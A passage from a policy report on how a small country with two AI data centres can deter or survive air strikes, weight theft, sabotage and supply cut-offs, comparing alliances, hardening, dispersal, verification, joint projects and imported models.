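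The guarantee does not have to define exactly which attacks it covers. Delaney notes that nobody knows what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that no NATO country would respond. Ambiguity works less well against small attacks. Estonia had been in NATO for three years when it suffered cyberattacks in 2007, but the alliance did not respond with force. A neighbour could damage a programme through a series of incidents, each too small for the ally to risk a war over.

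The United States has not settled what it would do about attacks on its own AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no US office is responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to threats against AI. Most of the important systems belong to private companies, and Washington has made no clear commitment to protect them. An ally can hardly expect a firmer promise for its data centres than American companies have for theirs. A defence treaty would probably still cover an air raid on the ally's territory, but few treaties mention stolen model weights.

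For deterrence to work, the ally also has to care about what the neighbour would destroy. It might welcome the loss of a competing programme, even if it objected to the attack on its partner. American equipment and customers at the site would give Washington a stronger reason to respond. Chatham House describes the UAE as a valued partner of the United States, partly because Emirati investment helps to maintain American dominance in AI. It also warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change.

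Iran attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, even though both countries hosted American companies and forces. The attacks are weak evidence against the value of an alliance, because the United States was already bombing Iran and Iran had little additional American retaliation to fear. In the example above, the ally's share of the expected loss would fall from 80 to almost nothing once the ally was at war with the neighbour, and the threshold would drop back to about 5 per cent. The American presence had also given Iran a reason to attack.

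An ally's security guarantee protects a data centre best in peacetime, when a hostile neighbour can still avoid war with the ally. South Korea's alliance with the United States may discourage North Korea from starting a war over a data centre, but it would do much less to deter an attack on the data centre if war broke out for another reason. A country is in the worst position if its ally often fights its neighbour, because those conflicts may lead the neighbour to attack the data centre.

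Having customers from many countries did not protect the Gulf sites either. Gupta notes that the facilities served clients of widely varying geopolitical alignments, so by attacking them Iran showed it was willing to disrupt states with which it had no quarrel. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran’s Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* says the attacks show how a weaker state can threaten valuable economic targets. Such a state is hard to deter when its drones are cheap and it has few comparable assets to lose.

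### Withholding chipmaking machines and materials

Some middle powers could threaten to withhold goods that the AI leaders need. Leicht calls one version of this a "coercion shield", which would protect the $500 billion project that a group of democracies might build together. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the group would stop supplying raw materials and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips and come only from the Dutch company ASML. If South Korea and Japan joined, the group could also withhold memory chips.

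This protection works partly through Nvidia, which cannot sell chips if its manufacturers lack the machines or memory to make them. Leicht expects the company to press Washington to keep sales going. The group would be asking only for permission to keep buying chips, and American leaders who thought the project would fail might rather tolerate it than risk their own chip supply.

Leicht considers this very risky. The group would use up its best bargaining asset on protecting one project instead of securing access to American models. Washington could also break the group apart by offering one member large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, and without South Korea the threat to withhold memory chips would be much weaker. One remedy is to have members pay most of their contributions in advance and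 make them non-refundable.

The threat would also be slow to take effect, because chip factories can keep using the EUV machines they already have. It would probably weaken over several years as the superpowers built up their own suppliers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that middle powers will lose further influence if large parts of their economies are automated by companies based in the superpowers.

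With a coercion shield, a state answers an embargo with an embargo of its own, so the response matches the offence. It is a poor response to bombing or theft by a neighbour that makes no advanced chips, because losing access to EUV machines would barely affect that neighbour. Few states could use a coercion shield alone anyway. The Netherlands has ASML and South Korea has its memory chips, but the two-site country produces nothing that others could not buy elsewhere.

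### Kill switches on American data centres

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes another way for allies to hold the United States to a bargain. Allies would keep supplying chips and chipmaking equipment in return for access to the best American models. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell to China instead. Forethought concedes that governments are far from considering such a threat today.

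The bargain could fail once the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies' chips. The allies would therefore demand kill switches in advance, so that they could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access to the models. Forethought credits this idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also mentions a related one, putting the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Both ideas are meant to solve Fearon's commitment problem by giving other states the means to punish a rising state, which might make its promises believable.

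The practical obstacles look severe. Washington would have to give foreign governments power over its most valuable machines, and might secretly disable the switches once it had superintelligence. A hacker who got control of a switch could knock out machines in seconds, which would otherwise take an air force. The allies would also have to agree on who could use the switches. If any one government could, the most reckless would decide, but if all had to agree, Washington could prevent their use by winning over just one. A government that used its switch would destroy the service it wanted back and would have attacked a nuclear power.

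Even a perfect kill switch would not deter the two-site country's neighbour, because it concerns access to American AI. Forethought advises middle powers against trying to develop frontier AI themselves. It recommends that those with nuclear weapons keep the ability to retaliate after a first strike, which would strengthen their position in negotiations with a much more powerful United States.

### Theft and covert sabotage

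A state can punish a theft only if it notices the theft, identifies the thief and decides to act. Suppose the two-site country has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a theft, a 60 per cent chance of then identifying the neighbour with enough confidence to respond, and a 50 per cent chance of then responding. If the response would do 100 units of damage to the neighbour, the expected punishment is only 9 units. For an air raid, which the country would certainly notice and could almost always trace, the same response gives an expected punishment of nearly 50 units. To deter theft equally well, the country would have to threaten more than 500 units of damage, and a threat so far out of proportion to a copied file is hard to believe.

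A stolen model may stop being useful before the victim identifies the thief. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States can usually trace a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving its findings to the public. A small state with a smaller intelligence service may have to ask its ally for help, and the ally might be slow to reveal what it knows. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another country's style of code and communication. If the two-site country punished the wrong state, it would make a new enemy and the thief would go unpunished.

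The law and custom of espionage also make theft hard to punish. Most governments spy, including the ones a small state would ask for help, and no general treaty forbids it. The usual responses are expulsions, criminal charges and sanctions, which don't recover the weights and can only discourage the next theft. Gekker and colleagues recommend that Washington decide in advance how it would respond to different kinds of attack on AI, and a small state could do the same with few resources. They also warn that a state shows its enemies what is worth stealing if it publicly declares which AI assets it considers vital.

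Covert sabotage may look like an ordinary fault, because cooling systems can fail and training runs can go wrong without anyone interfering. MIRI points out that developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to an earlier checkpoint, so much of the damage from sabotage would be temporary. It also cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them.

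For a small state, the comparable danger is a steady loss of time through incidents that are each too minor to bring in its ally. Delaney suggests that an attacker could even falsely claim to have hidden malicious code in a model, which might make the owner afraid to use it for sensitive work. A national laboratory with few security specialists would struggle to prove that its model was clean, and the state would find it hard to justify retaliating for an intrusion that may never have happened.

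Because punishment works poorly here, a small state has to rely mostly on making theft and sabotage difficult. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry resilient.

### What the law of armed conflict allows

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building, even one that civilians also use, is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally regard this test as binding on all states.

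One military customer can therefore make a data centre a lawful target, but not automatically. The attacker must assess how the enemy's forces use the building now or firmly intend to use it. It must also take precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much the loss of data or online services counts when nobody is hurt.

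If the two-site country ran its air-defence software at the main site, the neighbour could make a strong legal case for bombing that site during a war. If the site only trained a chatbot and served civilian ministries, the case would be weak, even if the neighbour feared that the chatbot might strengthen the country's economy. A peacetime raid would need a further justification, because the United Nations Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and the possibility that a data centre might become dangerous in five years does not provide one.

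The same rules limit retaliation. The country could use necessary and proportionate force to defend itself after an air raid, but it could not bomb a civilian data centre just because the neighbour had done so. A refinery that supplied the neighbour's army might be a lawful target. Most lawyers would not treat the theft of model weights as an armed attack, so it would not justify a military response.

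These rules probably do little to restrain a hostile government directly. Iran argued that its targets served the American military, and another attacker could say the same about almost any large cloud provider. The rules may matter more to the ally, which would find it easier to defend a plainly civilian site than one used to run an air war.

### The two-site country against three opponents

The table scores the country's best available threat against each opponent on three tests, from 0 (fails) to 2 (passes). Credibility is whether the opponent would believe the threat, speed is whether the response would come soon enough to matter, and fit is whether the response would be proportionate. The scores are judgements. A threat that scores 0 on any test is usually ineffective.

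| Opponent and action | Best threat | Credibility | Speed | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, air strike | Its own forces and the ally's | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbour, theft or covert sabotage | Sanctions, expulsions or a cyberattack | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hostile great power, air strike | The ally's forces | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hostile great power, theft or covert sabotage | Public accusation and sanctions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
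| Own ally, chip embargo | Trade restrictions | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The country is most likely to deter an air strike by its neighbour, because the response could be quick and proportionate. However, the ally might not join in. Deterrence also depends on the neighbour's government caring about its losses, which it may not do if it expects to fall from power anyway.

A hostile great power has less to fear from retaliation. Suppose it expects to lose 2 to the country's own forces and sees a 5 per cent chance that the ally would respond, which would mean a loss of 400. Including a direct loss of 3, its expected loss from attacking is 25. If it feared a loss of 1,000 from the programme, as the neighbour does, it would gain by striking once it thought that loss more than 5 per cent likely. But a great power with better models of its own has less to fear from the programme. If it feared a loss of 100,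 the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. The country is fairly safe from such a power as long as its programme remains modest, but it would need a much firmer guarantee from its ally if it approached the frontier.

The country has almost no leverage over its ally. It could restrict trade, but it sells nothing that the ally needs urgently. It could turn to another great power for chips and protection, but that would take years and might fail. A serious quarrel over chips could also make the neighbour doubt that the ally would defend the country. If the neighbour stopped believing in the guarantee altogether, the threshold for an air strike would fall from 21 per cent to about 5 per cent.

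## Ways to reduce exposure, and what each one costs

The two-site country's threats do little to deter theft, and their power to deter an air strike depends on an ally that might not help. The country therefore has good reason to reduce what an enemy could destroy, steal or withhold. It can protect the sites it has, show its neighbour that they are harmless, build AI jointly with other countries, or stop trying to approach the frontier. Some cheap measures are worth taking almost regardless of the threat, but some expensive ones could provoke an attack.

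### Protecting the sites at home

An offline backup is the cheapest protection. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu, who recommends storing copies of data in distant regions, even though moving data that far costs more. If an attack destroyed both of the two-site country's data centres halfway through a training run, a recent checkpoint stored abroad would save the six months of work already done.

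Many countries legally require organisations to keep their data within certain borders, so backups often end up in the same war zone as the originals, as Wolde-Lule points out in *Datacentres are a great target and AZs don't help*. The government might have to exempt its own model from such a law. Each backup also gives a thief another copy to steal. Encrypting the backup and storing the key elsewhere reduces that risk, but the backup is useless if the key is lost.

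Chips are harder to protect than files. Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers, told Jones that an underground data centre hardened against nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as a new building above ground. A shelter for a typical data centre might cost $200 million, before power, cooling and servers. That is about $100 million more than a building above ground, and would add less than 2 per cent to the price of the two-site country's main site, because most of the money goes on the equipment inside.

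The delay from building underground matters more than the expense. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with 18 months to three years above ground. The country might wait an extra year and a half, twice the delay from losing its main site. It would do better to put its next data centre underground than to postpone the current one.

Simpler measures can protect a site that already exists. According to Reuters, the UAE's redesign will probably include blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, interceptors and jamming equipment. Officials may also put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The extra cooling could matter as much as the concrete. Wolde-Lule notes that a data centre's most critical components sit outside the server hall, and that an attacker can shut down the whole site by hitting its chillers.

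Air defence has to stop nearly everything to keep an ordinary building safe. If it has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each drone and the attacker sends ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 89 per cent. Even if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance is 40 per cent. Air defence therefore works best for a building that can survive a hit or two. The interceptors would also have to be taken from another site, perhaps an airfield or a city. They are lawful military targets, so placing them beside a civilian data centre puts the site in new danger.

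Stronger security protects the weights but does nothing against missiles. The two-site country could aim for SL3, which is much less demanding than SL5, with its isolated networks and sealed rooms. SL3 would still slow research and exclude foreign researchers who fail or refuse vetting, but it might help the country keep better access to foreign technology. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a leading state preparing for conflict may restrict what it shares with countries it considers vulnerable to espionage or chip smuggling.

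### Spreading the compute over more sites

More sites make it harder to destroy the whole programme but easier to steal from it. Suppose an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each site, and a thief has a 10 per cent chance of breaching each one. With *n* sites, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the chance that a thief breaches at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table assumes that the country divides its compute equally among the sites and keeps a copy of the weights at each.

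| Number of sites | At least one site survives | At least half the compute survives | A theft somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 19% |
| 4 | 59% | 18% | 34% |
| 8 | 83% | 6% | 57% |

Going from two sites to eight more than doubles the chance that some compute survives, but cuts the chance that at least half survives from 36 to 6 per cent. The average share that survives is a fifth, however many sites there are. Dispersal is therefore much more useful to a country that needs a minimum service after an attack, such as a model for its ministries, than to one that wants to finish a large training run.

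Dispersal works better if the attacker is short of weapons. Suppose it has 16 missiles, each with an 18 per cent chance of destroying its target. Firing eight at each of two sites gives the 80 per cent chance of destroying each site used in the example. If the compute is spread over eight sites, the attacker can fire only two missiles at each, and the chance falls to 33 per cent. The country would then keep two-thirds of its compute on average. An enemy with thousands of cheap drones would not face this limit.

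All the percentages in the table assume independence, meaning that the loss of one site does not change the chances of losing the others. Real attacks can break that assumption, as Iran's did when it hit several of Amazon's zones at once. Reliance on a single power grid or air-defence radar could also cause all eight sites to fail together. In the extreme case, where either all sites survive or none do, the chance of saving anything stays at 20 per cent however many sites there are.

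Thefts at different sites can also have a common cause. If one stolen password opens every site, adding sites does not increase the chance of theft, which stays at 10 per cent. Using different software and operators at each site would make it harder to break into all of them at once, but would give a thief more kinds of weakness to try. MIRI notes that sabotage by cyberattack is similarly unlikely to disable all of a programme's hardware if different organisations run different kinds of machines.

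The country can avoid much of the trade-off by keeping secret weights at only two of its eight sites. The chance of theft then stays at 19 per cent, while the chance that some compute survives rises to 83 per cent. The other six sites can run open-weight models and public services. If an attack destroys the two secure sites, the government can load its encrypted backup onto the remaining machines. The main drawback is that the government could no longer use all eight sites to train one secret model. It would also need guards, engineers and a power connection at every site.

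### How a rush to harden can provoke an attack

Hardening discourages an attack once it is finished, but a neighbour that sees it coming may strike first. Suppose the neighbour fears a loss of 1,000, sees a 3 per cent chance that the danger is real, and expects to know for certain in two years, before any harm occurs. A strike would avert half that loss but bring the neighbour a loss of 8, including from retaliation. If it strikes now, its expected gain is 0.03 × 500 − 8, or 7. If it waits, it can strike only if the danger proves real, which raises its expected gain to 0.03 × (500 − 8), or about 15, so it waits.

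Now suppose the country announces that its chips will be underground in two years. By striking the finished bunker, the neighbour would avert only a fifth of the loss and would lose 15 itself. The expected gain from waiting falls to 0.03 × (200 − 15), or about 5.6, which is less than 7, so the neighbour attacks while the chips are still exposed. If the bunker had existed from the start, the neighbour would have lost more by striking on suspicion than it gained.

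It is therefore safest to finish the shelter before installing the chips. For an existing site, the government can begin with work that takes weeks, such as adding spare cooling, and ask its ally to lend air defences during the longer construction. Secrecy is not a dependable substitute. Six people described the UAE's redesign to Reuters, for example, although the UAE had not announced it.

### Showing a neighbour that the programme is harmless

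A neighbour that believes a programme is harmless has little reason to attack it, however exposed it is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could give adversaries good reason to believe it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their answer depends on who would be willing to send a given signal.

An expensive gesture doesn't show that a state is peaceful if an aggressive government would make it too. Suppose a state spends heavily on a joint research centre with its rival. A peaceful government might do this to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would do it too, because it gains even more from avoiding an attack until it is strong. A better signal makes the state worse off only if it later breaks its promise. For example, the state could stake its reputation on a public commitment, or put money in escrow and get it back by keeping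 its word.

Patell and Guest doubt that such penalties would restrain a superpower on the verge of dominating the world, because the prize could be worth more than any deposit. A small state has much less to gain by cheating. Suppose the two-site country could gain the equivalent of $500 million by secretly using a civilian data centre for military work, with a 50% chance that inspectors would catch it. With a deposit of just over $1 billion, the country would lose money on average by cheating. That is a large sum for a small state, but it could be raised, and the country would get it back.

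The neighbour would still need to trust whoever held the deposit and judged violations. Patell and Guest also warn that a state's intentions can change, for instance when a new government takes office. Regular talks can reveal such changes, but what a state says is weak evidence on its own. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint and assurance for the United States and China.

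The country's dependence on foreign chips could make its promises more believable if the supplier agreed to stop deliveries whenever inspectors found forbidden military work. But the supplier is probably the country's ally, and the neighbour may suspect that the ally would ignore a violation or even encourage it.

Inspectors would have to establish that the known models lack dangerous abilities and that no other models exist. Patell and Guest consider both difficult to verify. An owner with access to the weights can cheaply retrain a model to do things it previously refused, so inspectors would also have to check that nobody had altered it since the test. A small state can more easily prove that it has no hidden models, because it imports nearly all its chips and the seller has records. Even so, a secret project with 1,000 chips would use only about 1 per cent of the two-site country's stock,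 so the chip count would have to be very accurate.

Special hardware might eventually help. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a security processor that would sit with each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could report what the chip had done, or block forbidden work, without revealing the owner's data. They think it would be relatively feasible to limit a model's size or its total training computation, but much harder to limit what the model can do, because the tests would have to work even if the developer tried to hide its model's abilities.

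A limit on training would not address all of the neighbour's fears. The neighbour might still worry about a small drone-recognition model that takes little computing to train, or about the country running thousands of copies of an open-weight model to find flaws in the neighbour's software. Aarne and Petrie say it would be quite difficult for a chip even to detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carried parcels or bombs.

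The processors would need checking too. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Testing three in 1,000 would raise that chance to 95 per cent. At that rate, the two-site country would test about 260 of its 87,000 chips. The technology may be several years away, and a small buyer could not make Nvidia adopt it.

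It could also make the country less secure. Some versions would need a renewable licence to keep the chips running. A supplier that controlled the licence, or had hidden a flaw in it, could shut down both data centres remotely. At present, most of the chips would still work after two years of an embargo. A design with parts from two rival blocs would make a hidden flaw harder to exploit, but each chip would cost somewhat more.

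Until such hardware exists, a small state can show some of a model's limits without handing over the weights by letting foreign experts question the model on a machine in the state's own laboratory. Strictly limiting the number of questions would make the model much harder to copy by distillation, which requires training on a great many answers. This arrangement should work fairly well for a civilian chatbot, but it would be dangerous for an air-defence model because the questioning could reveal which aircraft the model misses.

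Letting a neighbour's inspectors test a model on site shows them only what that model can do. The neighbour may still suspect that a better one is hidden elsewhere, and its inspectors may learn details about the building that would help in a later attack. Using experts from a neutral country would reduce that risk. If the host country later ended the visits, the neighbour might become more suspicious than if they had never begun.

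### Building AI with other countries

Small states could also pool their resources. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that, without pooling, middle-sized economies must either adopt American or Chinese AI, which gives the supplier power over them, or avoid foreign AI and fall behind in productivity and military strength. They cite the research laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for sharing the costs.

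Pooling makes economic sense because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many countries later use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster of chips will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, more than twice what the two-site country spent on both sites. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and hope to recruit many of them.

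Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier would cost a coalition about $500 billion over four years. He concedes that some of his figures could be far off, but thinks they have the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to limit political opposition at home, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
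| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Rented compute and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues expect the infrastructure to cost only tens of billions. Their estimate is lower than Leicht's partly because they price individual clusters and training runs, while he adds years of experiments, staff and politics. They also hope that clever methods can replace some of the spending, as DeepSeek's seemed to do. Leicht considers the low figures quoted for Chinese models misleading because they leave out most of the research behind the final run. His estimate looks closer to the truth, given that five American companies are likely to spend over $700 billion on capital projects this year.

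A coalition would be harder for a hostile neighbour to attack than the two-site country alone. If the country hosted part of a joint project, and the other members' armed forces raised the retaliation that the neighbour expected from 5 to 400, the threshold for a strike would rise from 1.6 to about 81 per cent, as in the earlier example. If the project also had ten equal sites, so that destroying the one in this country would avert only a tenth of the loss, no probability would be high enough to justify the attack.

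But a coalition that reached the frontier could frighten a superpower that had ignored the members' separate programmes. If the superpower feared a loss of 10,000 and could avert half of it by attacking, its threshold for attacking would be about 8 per cent, even if it expected to lose 400 to retaliation. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state, because researchers work better together and concentrated compute performs somewhat better, but an attacker would then need to destroy fewer sites. Leicht would spread the data centres among several host countries, partly because no single grid could power them all quickly.

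The protection also depends on whether members would fight to defend each other's data centres. An attacker could choose the host with the fewest allies and gamble that the other members would only protest. A treaty that defined an attack on one site as an attack on all would make the threat of retaliation more credible, but some governments would refuse to join on those terms.

Theft would become a more serious danger. A frontier model is worth stealing, and a thief could target the member with the worst security. If ten sites held the weights and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be about 65 per cent. The coalition could lower this risk by keeping the weights in two or three countries, but the other members would then have to trust the hosts to share the finished model.

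Members might also leave, especially if the United States offered them a better deal. If a host left with a fifth of the compute when six months of training remained, the others could finish the run with a delay of only a month and a half. The loss of trust would be harder to repair. The departing government might also keep a copy of the weights and know how the project trained its models, and could share both with a superpower.

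The early, non-refundable payments that Leicht proposes might discourage members from leaving, but a departing member's researchers would still know the methods they had learned. Splitting the decryption key among several governments would stop any one member from taking a usable copy of the weights. It would also let a few members block the others' access in a dispute, so the rules would have to say how many key holders are needed to decrypt the weights.

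Joining Leicht's project would be a large financial risk for the two-site country, given that it would probably have very little influence. The $8 to 9 billion it spent on its own sites would buy a share of less than 2 per cent. Abecassis and colleagues think the investment would be worthwhile even if the project failed to reach the frontier, because members would still have better data, infrastructure and researchers. Leicht thinks a failed attempt would leave them with a second-rate developer that depended on subsidies, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that probably no treasury would happily buy a share today.

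A joint project would also leave its members dependent on foreign chips. The blueprint assumes that American companies will keep supplying them, and Leicht's coercion shield would risk the members' own semiconductor exports to preserve that supply.

### Using AI without building it at the frontier

Most small states will probably do better by buying or borrowing good AI and using it well than by training their own. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can still compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that does this has fewer secrets to steal and no training run for a neighbour to interrupt. However, the Foundation for American Innovation's summary lists durable access to imported models among the open questions.

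Leicht prefers a trade of compute for access. A country offers an American AI company a site for a data centre, and the company promises to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He told 80,000 Hours that a gigawatt built within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal. The company would then have a financial reason to lobby Washington against cutting the country off.

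No existing deal seems to include such a promise. Leicht says the UAE struggled just to persuade Washington to let it import the chips. Talks on a technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after American negotiators brought in food safety standards. This is one reason Leicht would rather deal with companies than governments. Company promises have limits too. OpenAI has partly withdrawn from its planned data centre in Norway.

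Such a deal could also put the host in more danger from a neighbour. Iran justified its attacks on data centres in the Gulf partly by citing their American owners' military work. The two-site country would gain better models and perhaps a more committed ally, but its neighbour might start to see the data centre as part of the American war effort. The arrangement is safer for a country without a hostile state across the border.

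Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers, each with different risks. The first is to specialise in something that others need, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's machines. This creates bargaining power, but it takes large investments and a good guess about future demand. A country can also lose the advantage if a foreign company buys the firm that provides it. Britain lost control of the AI laboratory DeepMind when Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House considers a major strategic loss.

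A country can align itself with one superpower. It gets good technology quickly, but has to follow its patron's priorities and may lose access to the rival's markets and technology. It can also share infrastructure and bargaining power with similar countries, which makes it harder for a superpower to isolate any one of them. But sharing doesn't make them independent. Most EU members, for example, still rely on American cloud companies and models.

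The last strategy is to hedge by combining several suppliers, as Japan does with American chips and cloud services, domestic telecoms companies and its own Japanese-language models. If one supplier withdraws, the country can switch to another. Connecting systems that were not designed to work together takes skilled engineers and money. Chatham House also warns that American, Chinese and European partners may all become suspicious. Hedging best suits the two-site country's civilian services. For air defence, the country probably has to align with its ally, whose forces it would fight beside.

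Open-weight models make hedging much easier, because a supplier cannot switch off a file that the country already has. But some licences forbid military use, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing their strongest models. A country that relies on open weights could therefore keep its current model but have no better one to replace it.

The country could also publish its model's weights. This would remove the reason to steal them and let foreign experts check what the model can do, but the government could never withdraw them. Leicht expects Washington to object to a publicly funded open model only four months behind the frontier, because it would undercut American companies and soon give every hostile group the same abilities. A model a year behind should cause less trouble, because anyone can already download a better one.

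A developer that stays a few months behind the leaders can help a country through short interruptions in access to the best models. In June 2026 two leading models became unavailable for less than three weeks, and an older model would have kept a ministry working until they returned. Leicht overlooks this use and sees little strategic purpose in such a developer, arguing that the follower's model will not be good enough if Washington withholds the strongest models, and that the country can import better ones if it doesn't.

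The June cut-off also supports the main objection to importing AI, that dependence is itself a vulnerability. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that the main concern abroad was a US "kill switch" over models. Abecassis and colleagues add that a supplier could copy sensitive data, hold back its best models or impose worse trading terms. They consider governments especially exposed, because citizens cannot switch to another tax office if the foreign company's AI it relies on fails.

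The objection is right, but a national programme removes only part of the dependence. The two-site country still needs foreign chips, and its researchers still use foreign coding agents. Running its own model on its own chips gives it years to adjust, whereas a country that rents a foreign model can lose it in an evening.

A country could gain most of that time without training a frontier model. About 1,200 modern chips could run 100 copies of a very large open-weight model, enough to keep essential ministries going. At the two-site country's cost per chip, they would cost about $120 million, less than 2 per cent of what that country spent on its sites. A country with such a reserve could divide the chips among several ordinary buildings and use better imported models on normal days. The reserve would be too small to train a competitive successor, so the country would have to give up the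 programme's original ambition.

### Preparing to live through other countries' AI race

A small state can also prepare for trouble it cannot prevent. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) advises the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster during the race to AGI, whoever gets there first. It recommends a more resilient AI industry and defences against new weapons that use AI. The strategy is meant to leave leaders with as many choices as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

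The advice concerns a superpower, but it may suit small states even better, because they have less influence over the race. The two-site country could repair vulnerable software in its power grid, train officials to work when AI services fail, and buy defences against drones. These measures would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly. They would also give the neighbour little to fear, unless it thought better defences would embolden the country to attack.

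RAND suggested in July 2026 that resilience could become a source of national advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common. That is plausible for a country that keeps its banks and hospitals open when other countries cannot. But resilience will not produce a leading model or give the country much influence over those who have one, and voters rarely reward a government for preventing a disaster.

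### Matching the options to the two-site country's risks

The table compares the options against the three risks that matter most to the two-site country. The entries are judgements that assume the country carries out each measure competently.

| Option | Air strike by the neighbour | Theft of the weights | Loss of foreign chips or models | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted backup abroad | Saves the model but not the chips | Slightly worse, with one more copy to steal | Little effect | Losing the key |
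| Hardening and air defence | Helps once finished | Little effect | Little effect | Delay, and a reason to strike early |
| Stronger security | Little effect | Helps | May keep suppliers willing | Slower research |
| Eight sites instead of two | Helps preserve a minimum service | Worse if every site has the weights | Little effect | Less efficient training |
| Outside testing and an escrow deposit | Helps if the neighbour believes the results | Small added risk | Little effect | Reveals details of the sites |
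| Hardware guarantees | May help in several years | May help | Worse if the supplier can turn off the chips | Unproven technology |
| Multinational frontier project | Helps, but may provoke a superpower | Worse | Helps only while suppliers and members cooperate | About $500 billion, shared |
| Imported models with a small reserve | Helps, with less to destroy | Helps, with little to steal | Worse, though the reserve buys time | Gives up an advanced national model |
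| Publishing the weights | Little effect | Removes the motive | Little effect | No way to withdraw the model |
| General resilience | Limits the harm to the country | Little effect | Limits the harm to the country | No influence over the leaders |
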